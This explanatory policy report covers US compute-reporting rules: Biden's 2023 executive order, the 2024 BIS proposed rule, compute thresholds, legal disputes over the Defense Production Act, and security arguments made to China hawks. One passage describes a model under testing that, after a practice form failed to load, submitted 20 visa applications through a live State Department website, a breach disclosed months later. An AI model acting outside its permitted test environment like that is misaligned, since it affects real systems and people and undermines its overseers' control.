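# National-Security Arguments to China Hawks for Reporting Computing Power Inside the United States

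## Compute reporting and the China hawks it is meant to persuade

Compute reporting is a legal requirement that companies tell the government about large concentrations of AI computing power, such as where the big sites are, how large a model a company is training, or who rents the machines. The Biden administration created such a requirement by executive order in October 2023, and the Commerce Department proposed a standing rule in 2024. The order met resistance in Congress, much of it from Republicans, whose party also leads the push to keep American AI chips out of China.

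Advocates of compute reporting have tried to persuade legislators who are hawkish on China with national-security arguments. They argue that the government must know where the strongest models are, that reports would expose theft and smuggling, and that it needs the data to set export policy.

### What compute is, and why frontier training takes so much of it

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Engineers count it in operations, each of which is one arithmetic step by a chip. They measure a training run by its total operations and a computing cluster by how many operations it can perform per second. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one run.

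During training, a model processes data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to training, all of which depend on human talent. Performance improves fairly predictably as developers add compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, so developers have spent more on it. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. The compute a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so companies made up the difference by buying more chips.

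The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, took roughly 5×10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, the 2022 chip that analysts use as a standard of comparison, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. At that speed, a single H100 would need nearly 16,000 years for the Grok 4 run. A hundred thousand of them would need about 58 days, and longer in practice, since chips sit idle part of the time until data arrives or other chips finish their work.

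Epoch AI sees economic reasons to expect that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, which limits how far a developer can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. Spreading one run over several distant sites is less efficient, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains. Developers therefore build giant single sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site held the record, with computing power equivalent to about 760,000 H100s. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, and Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could already do 23 such runs a month.

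### Why researchers consider compute easier to govern

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why a government can get a grip on compute when the other inputs slip away.

Compute is detectable. The largest known AI data center draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI, and is too large to build unnoticed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks these sites using satellite images and building permits. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. No one can keep others from using an algorithm once it is public, as the American government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

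Computing power can also be quantified. An inspector can count chips and look up their specifications, but no one has a good measure of a research team's talent. Finally, advanced chips come from a small number of suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Chip design is becoming somewhat less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data center graphics processors at over 90 percent, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's rival chip, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

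Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the trained model that comes out at the end, as follows:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supplier concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

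Tracking compute helps a government oversee the training of frontier models, but it is much less useful for overseeing their later use. Training needs a huge cluster, while a single copy of the finished model may run on a few dozen chips, so anyone who obtains the weights can use the model far from any site that a government watches.

Information about training has gaps too. A satellite image shows a building and its cooling plant, but not what the machines inside are doing. Ownership is also a poor guide to who is using the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, most of them owned by other companies. Reporting proposals therefore tend to cover training runs and customers as well as buildings.

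Compute is also only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, and a small specialized model, in biology for instance, can be dangerous even if its training used far less compute than a frontier model's. A reporting threshold, the amount of compute above which reporting is required, will miss such models and needs revision as the technology changes.

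### Reporting, testing, licensing and export control

People in Washington often conflate four measures that require quite different things of a company, such as an American developer about to begin a large training run.

Under a reporting rule, the developer tells an agency the size and location of its cluster and perhaps what it plans to train. The developer then continues its work, which the agency has no power to stop.

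Testing concerns the model rather than the machines. The developer, or a public body such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), checks whether the model can help an attacker break into a power grid, for example. A government can require companies to share test results, report on their clusters, or both, as the 2023 order did.

Licensing goes much further than reporting, because the developer must wait for permission and the government may refuse. Sastry and colleagues describe proposals to license the use of very large amounts of compute, and the standard objections that licenses keep newcomers out, concentrate power, and encourage the largest companies to capture the regulator.

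Export controls forbid the sale of chips, equipment or models to foreign buyers or require a license for it, but they do not regulate training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. In October 2022, BIS barred companies from selling Chinese organizations the chips most relevant to AI. The Trump administration has since allowed some of those sales to resume.

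A know-your-customer rule has both a domestic and a foreign side. It requires cloud companies to verify who rents their computing power, so an American company reports on a foreign customer.

Opposing licensing is not in itself a reason to oppose reporting, but the suspicion that reporting leads to licensing has some basis. Sastry and colleagues treat reporting as a foundation for stronger measures, including liability and the shutdown of an offending system after an incident, and an agency that knows about one training run is better placed to forbid the next.

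### What makes a legislator a China hawk

A China hawk is a policymaker who treats competition with China as a leading threat to American security and favors restrictive measures against China. A policymaker can be a China hawk without being hawkish on the rest of foreign policy. Responsible Statecraft (2023) calls Sen. Josh Hawley of Missouri an outspoken hawk on China, though he cast the Senate's only vote against admitting Sweden and Finland to NATO.

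Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, is a clear example of a China hawk on chips. Bloomberg Law calls him one in the headline of *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). At an event covered in the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *U.S. In ‘Indefinite’ AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), he said he hopes the United States will "never send" its AI chips to China. Rep. Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued at the same event that China's military will use the same compute that is sold to China for civil use.

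Rep. John Moolenaar of Michigan, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, is a little less absolute. He opposed renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, but his plan would let China buy chips marginally better than those it can mass-produce. The plan, described in the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, also aims to hold China's total AI compute to 10 percent of America's.

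Party is an imperfect guide to who is a China hawk. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) announced that Elizabeth Warren and two other Democrats had joined the Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts in backing Banks's chip bill. On the other side, Semafor reported that the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell together warned the Biden administration against "draconian restrictions" on chip exports. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) also separates hawks from a "tech right" of business leaders who see export controls as lost earnings.

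### Why chip controls and opposition to domestic oversight go together

David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, explained the hawks' reasoning to the Senate Banking Committee. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) calls compute China's "principal chokepoint" and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. If the American lead rests on compute, a rule that denies chips to China widens that lead, while one that slows American companies in using their own chips narrows it.

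Feith rejected the charge that export controls are inconsistent with light-touch regulation at home. He argued that free enterprise never required selling the most sensitive technologies to hostile powers. On this view, the two positions form a single policy of placing burdens on the rival but not on America.

Republicans who support the AI industry fear that domestic regulation will hand the technological lead to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025). The member who opened a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the 2023 order did not want to "stifle innovation" or have "China on our heels." The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 combines faster building at home with tougher controls on compute abroad. MeriTalk's *House Foreign Affairs Panel Plans to Soon Codify Trump AI Action Plan* reports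 that Mast's committee intended to write the plan into law. This combination is easier to show in the Republican program than in the views of individual legislators, since many of the order's loudest critics were expressing skepticism of regulation, not discussing chips.

Sitaraman (2020), in *Mapping the China Debate*, distinguishes "corporatist hawks," who want to protect the big technology companies as national champions, from "resilience hawks," who worry as much about concentrated wealth and power in America and accept regulation as part of the remedy. Corporatist hawks will tend to see a reporting duty as a handicap, while resilience hawks have less reason to object. These categories predate Washington's debate over compute thresholds, and Sitaraman admits they are stylized, so they are more useful for predicting reactions than for counting votes.

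Hawks of either kind will accept some burdens on American business when China is the target, but they tend to resist duties that target American companies themselves. Moolenaar is co-leading a bill to help cloud companies flag suspicious use and report misuse by adversaries, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). Feith wants the Commerce Department to police Chinese components inside American data centers.

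Another objection is legal and unrelated to China. The 2023 order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defense. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* reproduces an exchange in which Rep. Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress meant the law for wartime supplies of munitions. She replied that defense today includes AI, semiconductors and data centers. A legislator could accept every security argument for reporting and still agree with Obernolte, and the remedy would then be a new statute.

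### The five premises of a security argument for reporting

The security arguments differ in subject and share a form. Each depends on five premises:

1. The government lacks a certain fact about computing power in the United States.
2. That fact matters to competition with China.
3. Reporting would supply it.
4. No cheaper source would supply it.
5. The cost to American companies is smaller than the gain.

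A fact matters, in the sense of the second premise, if knowing it would change some official's decision. Reporting can supply the fact only if the company knows it and has reason to state it truthfully. Officials might get it more easily from satellite images, another agency's existing records, or a phone call to the company. Reporting takes staff time and also creates a security risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that a government file of strategically valuable compute data may become a prime target for espionage, which would harm both the companies and the country. More detailed reports may supply the fact more reliably, but they take more work to prepare and do more damage if they leak.

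The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the rest, should see only about a 33 percent chance that all five are true.

Suppose every American AI data center relies on a cooling fluid from one Chinese factory, and an advocate wants each company to report its stock. No agency knows the total, which matters because China could cut off the supply in a crisis and the US government would need to know how many weeks the stock would last. Companies can read the figure off a gauge and fill in the form in ten minutes. But only two importers bring in the fluid, and both already file monthly customs statements showing what each customer has bought and still holds. A clerk could add up those figures in an afternoon. The argument for company reports therefore fails because the government can get the total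 without them, even though the other four premises hold and the danger is just as real. If the importers stopped tracking what their customers held, the customs statements would no longer give the total, and the government would again have reason to ask the companies.

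## What the 2023 order and the 2024 proposed rule would have required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies to report on their most powerful AI models and largest computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a standing rule that September. It never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

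The United States has tried compute reporting only once, through a survey. BIS then designed a quarterly system, which never took effect, but the proposal is detailed enough to show what officials would have learned from it.

### What Biden ordered companies to report

Under Section 4.2(a) of the 2023 order (Federal Register, 2023), companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model," or had shown that they intended to, had to report on the model. Any company, person or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report it.

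The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and works in a wide range of settings. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping amateurs make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against such uses.

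Developers had to report:

- training under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company did in response.

Until federal guidance on testing came out, a company's report had to include the results of any tests it had run on specific dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests.

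Section 4.2(a) required cluster owners to report only that a cluster existed, where it was, and how much total computing power it had. They did not have to name their customers, though another part of Section 4.2 dealt with foreign customers of cloud companies. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, an official who wanted to know which developer was training on which machines would have had to match developers' reports to cluster owners' reports.

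### The survey of January 2024 and the quarterly rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its survey on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. It sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes the survey as a pilot.

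BIS published the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. It would have required companies to report every quarter, on their own initiative. It would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, any individual located in the United States, and organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. The rule was not limited to clusters in the United States, so an American company building a large cluster abroad through a branch would have had to report it. However, the rule appears not to have covered subsidiaries incorporated in other countries.

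A company would email BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October if it had crossed a threshold or planned to do so within six months. The email would only have to identify the activity. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one, though the deadline for clarifications could be extended. A company with nothing new to report would confirm that each quarter, and could stop after seven quarters in a row.

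*Example: a training run planned in spring*

A developer decides in March to begin a reportable training run in September. It lists the run in its April 15 email. BIS sends questions on May 1, and the answers are due by May 31, about three months before training starts. The developer may begin on schedule even if the answers don't satisfy BIS.

A second developer decides on April 20 to begin a similar run in June. Its next notice is due on July 15, when the run is already under way.

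The proposed rule committed BIS to asking about training, security measures, model weights and test results, along with other matters of safety or national security. This list left out the location and computing power of clusters, which Biden's order had made reportable and which BIS mentioned only in the explanatory text. Because the list was open-ended, BIS could still have asked about clusters, but an official who wanted a map of them would have had to rely on questions that BIS had not yet written.

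### The thresholds in chips and days

Biden set interim thresholds and told the Commerce Department to update them regularly. In its 2024 proposal, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the two main numbers and changed some of the conditions attached to them.

| | Order of 2023 (interim) | Proposed rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
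| Training run on mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical maximum speed for AI training | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Networking between machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of machines | A single data center | No such condition |

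In both versions, machines belong to one cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even if many pairs have no direct link. The higher networking-speed threshold would have exempted some clusters with slower links. Dropping the single-site condition could have covered clusters spread over several data centers, if the links between those centers were fast enough.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second is equivalent to about 100,000 of them. Meta's Prometheus site has more than seven times that much computing power.

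Chips in a training run deliver only part of their theoretical speed, and engineers call that part utilization. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster at the threshold performs 4×10^19 operations per second. It reaches 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A smaller cluster takes proportionally longer, so 50,000 H100s would need about 58 days to reach 10^26 operations. If nine months is the longest training run worth attempting, as Epoch AI suggests, about 11,000 H100s would be enough. A developer could therefore become reportable with roughly a tenth of the chips that make a cluster reportable. The cluster threshold matters mainly for owners who don't train large models themselves, such as a cloud company that rents out its machines.

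The figure of 100,000 chips also depends on how a chip's speed is measured. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* cites Nvidia's data sheet, which lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. That speed assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero and doubles its rated speed. BIS excluded sparsity, so the H100's speed under the proposed rule would have been about 990 trillion. A company using the advertised speed would have thought it reached the threshold at about 50,500 chips, but it would have needed about 101,000.

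BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Otherwise, a company could have halved its total by counting both steps as one operation.

It did not specify numerical precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and developers can do part of their training at the lower precision. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, is faster still, at roughly 2.25×10^15 operations per second per chip at 16 bits.

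| Chip and precision | Operations per second, without sparsity | Chips needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | About 0.99×10^15 | About 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | About 1.98×10^15 | About 50,500 |
| Blackwell generation, 16-bit | About 2.25×10^15 | About 44,000 |
| Blackwell generation, 8-bit | About 4.5×10^15 | About 22,000 |

A company with 60,000 H100s would be below the threshold if their speed were measured at 16 bits and above it at 8 bits. BIS would have had to specify in the final rule or in its instructions which precision to use, because a company near the threshold had an incentive to report the lower 16-bit figure.

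The training threshold is also out of date. BIS noted in September 2024 that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use," but training Grok 4 later took about five times as many. Had the rule taken effect with its thresholds unchanged, it would cover more companies every year as chips improve and training runs grow.

### Why BIS presented the rule as a defense survey

BIS proposed adding the new reporting requirement to its regulations on industrial base surveys, which it uses to find out whether American companies can supply what national defense requires. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who then ran BIS, said the rule would build on the agency's "long history" of such surveys.

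BIS wrote that the military's suppliers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that other countries are working to build foundation models into their defenses. It argued that American suppliers must be able to do the same, so the government needs to know how many companies are developing such models, or have the hardware to do so, to decide whether to stimulate more development.

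BIS also explained why it wanted the other information. An unreliable model could cause a fatal accident in military equipment, so the government needs to see how companies train and test their models. An enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected model, so the government needs to know about a model's cybersecurity before relying on it. Because foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons, the government also needs to know what dangerous capabilities developers have found and whether their safeguards can prevent theft.

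Inside Government Contracts suggested that this emphasis arose because BIS's authority to run the survey came from the Defense Production Act. It also expected the government to use the answers to identify models secure enough to buy for defense work. That is a more ordinary purpose than the ones advocates now present to China hawks. BIS mentioned foreign adversaries but never named China, and it did not propose using the reports to decide which chips to sell abroad.

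BIS called the information "extremely sensitive." Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would have barred officials from publishing or disclosing it unless the president determined that withholding it was contrary to the national defense. That restriction would not have stopped foreign spies from stealing the data. BIS had not decided how to store it and asked the public for suggestions.

The agency estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The wider dispute over how reporting affects America's lead includes whether the true burden would have been higher.

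### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Biden relied on the president's broad power to collect information under the Defense Production Act. The president may require reports from any person, and inspect that person's records, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, concluded that section 4.2 most likely rests on this part of the Act, which is separate from the power to put military orders first. The strongest point for Biden's side is that an order to send in a report is much closer to an industry study, which Congress had already authorized, than to the seizure of a factory.

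Opponents were organizing by the time the survey went out. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), a summary of a Politico article from that day, describes a campaign by technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists against the use of emergency powers to make companies hand over information. Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes led a letter from 20 states arguing that the Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a technology. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told a House hearing that the order would let the government surveil a whole industry for risks unrelated to production, according to The Washington Times (2024).

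Mehra (2025) makes the fullest legal case against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. Mehra concedes that the information clause would give a president considerable discretion, but points out that the information must serve the administration of the Act, whose purpose is to make sure that goods and services critical to defense are available. Presidents have used the Act to meet tangible needs for an oil pipeline, synthetic fuel research, ventilators and vaccines, but AI is not in short supply. Mehra concludes that the government wanted the reports so that it could prepare future regulation, which is not a purpose of the Act.

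Mehra adds that judges might apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. This part of the case is weaker because the brief contains no figure for the cost of compliance. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year does not obviously raise a major economic question, though political significance would have been easier to show.

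Several of the purposes Mehra attacks, such as preventing discrimination and labeling AI-generated content, also come from other parts of the order. Section 4.2(a) refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and by September 2024 BIS had tied each category of information to defense supply. The critics have a stronger objection to the rule's form. A study usually ends, but this one would have continued every quarter, covered plans as well as existing capacity, and let BIS add questions as it liked. This would have been close to supervision, even though BIS would have had no power to stop anyone.

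No court settled the matter before Trump revoked the order. Mehra's brief may be most useful to a China hawk for its account of what a president could lawfully do. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order would need a clear connection to defense capabilities, a specific threat, and measures that meet a tangible defense need. Mehra does not think Biden's thresholds and disclosures qualify, because Mehra believes they slow American developers and so help China. That objection is more about policy than law, and someone who rejected it could use the same test to defend a narrow duty to report, for example, attempts to steal model weights.

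Republican administrations have interpreted the Act more broadly than Biden's critics did. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in a dispute over the safety guardrails on the company's models. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said the government had never used the law to force a company to make a product the company considered unsafe. Such an order would have gone well beyond asking for a report. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to both parties' use of the Act, arguing that it has become an all-purpose tool for presidents who want to intervene in the economy.

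### What remained after the revocation

No federal law or rule in December 2026 requires American companies to report large training runs or computing clusters inside the United States.

Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This ended Biden's instruction to collect reports but did not formally withdraw the proposed rule. BIS had also cited the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order delegating powers under it as legal authority for the rule.

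The proposed rule was still on BIS's agenda in September 2025, among the rules at the final stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). An agenda entry does not oblige an agency to act, and this one may have been left over from the previous administration.

The entry for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in the policy database AGORA describes the rule as proposed and not enacted, and companies have no duty to comply with a proposal. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the Commerce Department's 2026 agenda, does not list the rule, even among those withdrawn. But the summary covers only regulations that affect trade, so the omission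 proves little about whether BIS has abandoned the rule or just left it alone.

Trump's main order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, told officials to design a voluntary framework for developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A developer may ask the government whether a model's cyber capabilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model." The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

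The order bars using this framework to create mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It neither creates nor rules out mandatory reporting. Its test is based on a model's capabilities, regardless of how much compute went into it. The Congressional Research Service warned that the system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

The government has also made binding demands of a single developer. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the move unprecedented. The letter did not require Anthropic to report its clusters or training runs.

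A future president who wanted to bring back the reports might not have to wait for Congress. The Defense Production Act's most recent extension ran until September 2026, according to Lawfare, but the government has kept using the law. Trump invoked it in October to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). In November, according to Newsroom America, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry. If the Act still lets BIS collect information from companies, as that survey suggests, BIS could send AI companies another questionnaire, and they could raise the same legal objections as in 2024.

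## The argument that government must know where the strongest models are

A government cannot defend against an AI capability, use it or plan around it without knowing that it exists. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos, a model Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The first 12 partners were American technology and financial companies, which were supposed to repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Such repairs take time, and an agency that first hears of a model on the day of its release has less time to make them.

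Compute could give the government earlier warning of strong models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often discover what a model can do only after it has been trained, or even released. Until recently, governments learned of new models from public announcements or from companies that chose to tell them. But a developer has to reserve machines for a training run, so it knows roughly how large the run will be before training starts. Belfield therefore treats the size of the run as a stand-in for capabilities that no one can yet measure.

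*Example: ten months of warning, or one*

Under the 2024 proposed rule, a developer planning a training run for mid-September would have had to list it in its notice of April 15. If training took three months and testing took two more, the model would be ready for its first outside users in mid-February, ten months after the notice. Under Executive Order 14409, the government might get access to the model in mid-January, if the developer chose to take part.

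With ten months' notice, an agency could hire testers, give them security clearances and bring forward upgrades to federal networks. But it would not yet know whether the model would be good at breaking into those networks. Belfield also expects only a few companies to train frontier models, each once or twice a year, so officials could guess much of a notice's contents. They would gain most from an unexpected notice, such as one from a company they did not know was training frontier models.

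### Ownership, training and capability

The phrase "where the strongest models are" conflates three facts: who owns the large clusters, what developers are training on them, and what the finished models can do.

A report on clusters shows clearly who owns a site, but the owner is often not the user. A report on training runs names the developer and gives the planned size and dates of the run, though the developer may stop the run early or extend it.

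Neither report covers what the model can do, which the 2023 order addressed through a separate requirement to submit test results. Finished models can also be moved, so a list of training sites soon stops showing where the models are. The order's requirement to report who held the weights came closer to identifying a model's location.

| Fact | What a compute report contains | What officials could learn without one in December 2026 |
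|---|---|---|
| Who owns the large clusters | Location and total computing power | The largest sites, from satellite images and permits |
| Who is using them | Nothing, unless the rule asks about customers | Outside estimates |
| What a developer is training | Size, dates and perhaps security measures | Whatever the developer volunteers |
| What the finished model can do | Nothing, unless test results come with it | Results of voluntary testing, and experience after release |

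### How much the government already knows

Officials know more about the largest data centers than about smaller ones, and Epoch AI already tracks the largest from public evidence. The government has its own satellites and access to utility records, so it should be able to track them at least as well. It does not need a new reporting requirement to learn that a $35 billion site exists.

Smaller sites are easier to miss. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the 11,000 H100s that could reach 10^26 operations in nine months need only about 15 megawatts. Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed that data centers of 25 megawatts or more publish their electricity and water use every year, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). This cluster would fall below that threshold too. But in nine months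 it would do only a fifth of the computing in Grok 4's training run, so an agency that overlooked it would miss a capable model, but probably not one of the strongest.

The government relies mainly on developers' cooperation to learn what the machines are computing, and since June 2026 it has had a formal framework for that cooperation. Executive Order 14409 has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be to make it a "covered frontier model." The decision draws on classified tests. The framework is open to models still under development, so the government can in principle learn about a model well before its release.

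A test of what a model can do to a network is more useful to the network's defenders than a count of computing operations. But the order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping to design a pathogen could fall outside them. A developer with no plans to release a model also has little reason to come forward.

CAISI is the other main source. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the government assesses frontier models itself and named CAISI as the body responsible, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it worked with the US government to test the model's safeguards before launch. The government therefore knows a fair amount about models close to release.

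Trump added a third source on September 29, when the White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes them as reflecting a preference for working with companies over regulating them. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, soon had to deal with an incident. Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice copy of the form failed to load. The model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, but Anthropic did not tell the department until October.

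The Force responded that developers had a national security obligation to disclose such incidents immediately, but it announced no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. It then put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. The next day, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during training, and these are also voluntary, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

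In December, six companies agreed to deadlines under the accord, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges are voluntary, set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and do not require a company to tell the government about a planned training run.

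The government knows, or could easily find out, who owns the biggest clusters, and it usually sees the strongest models shortly before the public does. It has no guaranteed way to learn about training that is planned or under way, or about models that companies keep for themselves. Of the three facts, what developers are training is the one most likely to require a compute report.

Voluntary disclosure also may not last. Companies have a reason to cooperate, because Kessler has warned them that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. But a company that expects disclosure to lead to a shutdown may share less. Sen. Josh Hawley, who supported Order 14409, would go further and make "that sort of reporting and monitoring mandatory," according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). His bill with Sen. Richard Blumenthal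 concerns reviews of advanced AI systems, so his support for mandatory reporting may not extend to compute.

### Whether compute still indicates capability

Belfield's proposals assume that more compute will keep producing more capable models. Belfield concedes that large algorithmic improvements, or advances in training across distant sites, would greatly weaken the case for the proposals.

*Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by half every eight months as algorithms improve. On that trend, a model that needed 10^26 operations in September 2024, when BIS proposed its rule, would need only about 10^25 in December 2026.

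A single reporting threshold therefore cannot both follow the strongest models and catch every model that reaches a certain dangerous capability. The first goal requires raising the threshold as frontier training runs grow, while the second requires cutting it by half every eight months. Advocates who speak of "the strongest models" have in effect chosen the rising threshold.

A count of operations leaves out gains in efficiency. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, each operation will achieve about 2.8 times as much each year. If frontier training compute also keeps growing fivefold a year, effective computing power will grow about 14-fold a year, and a training report would capture only the fivefold part.

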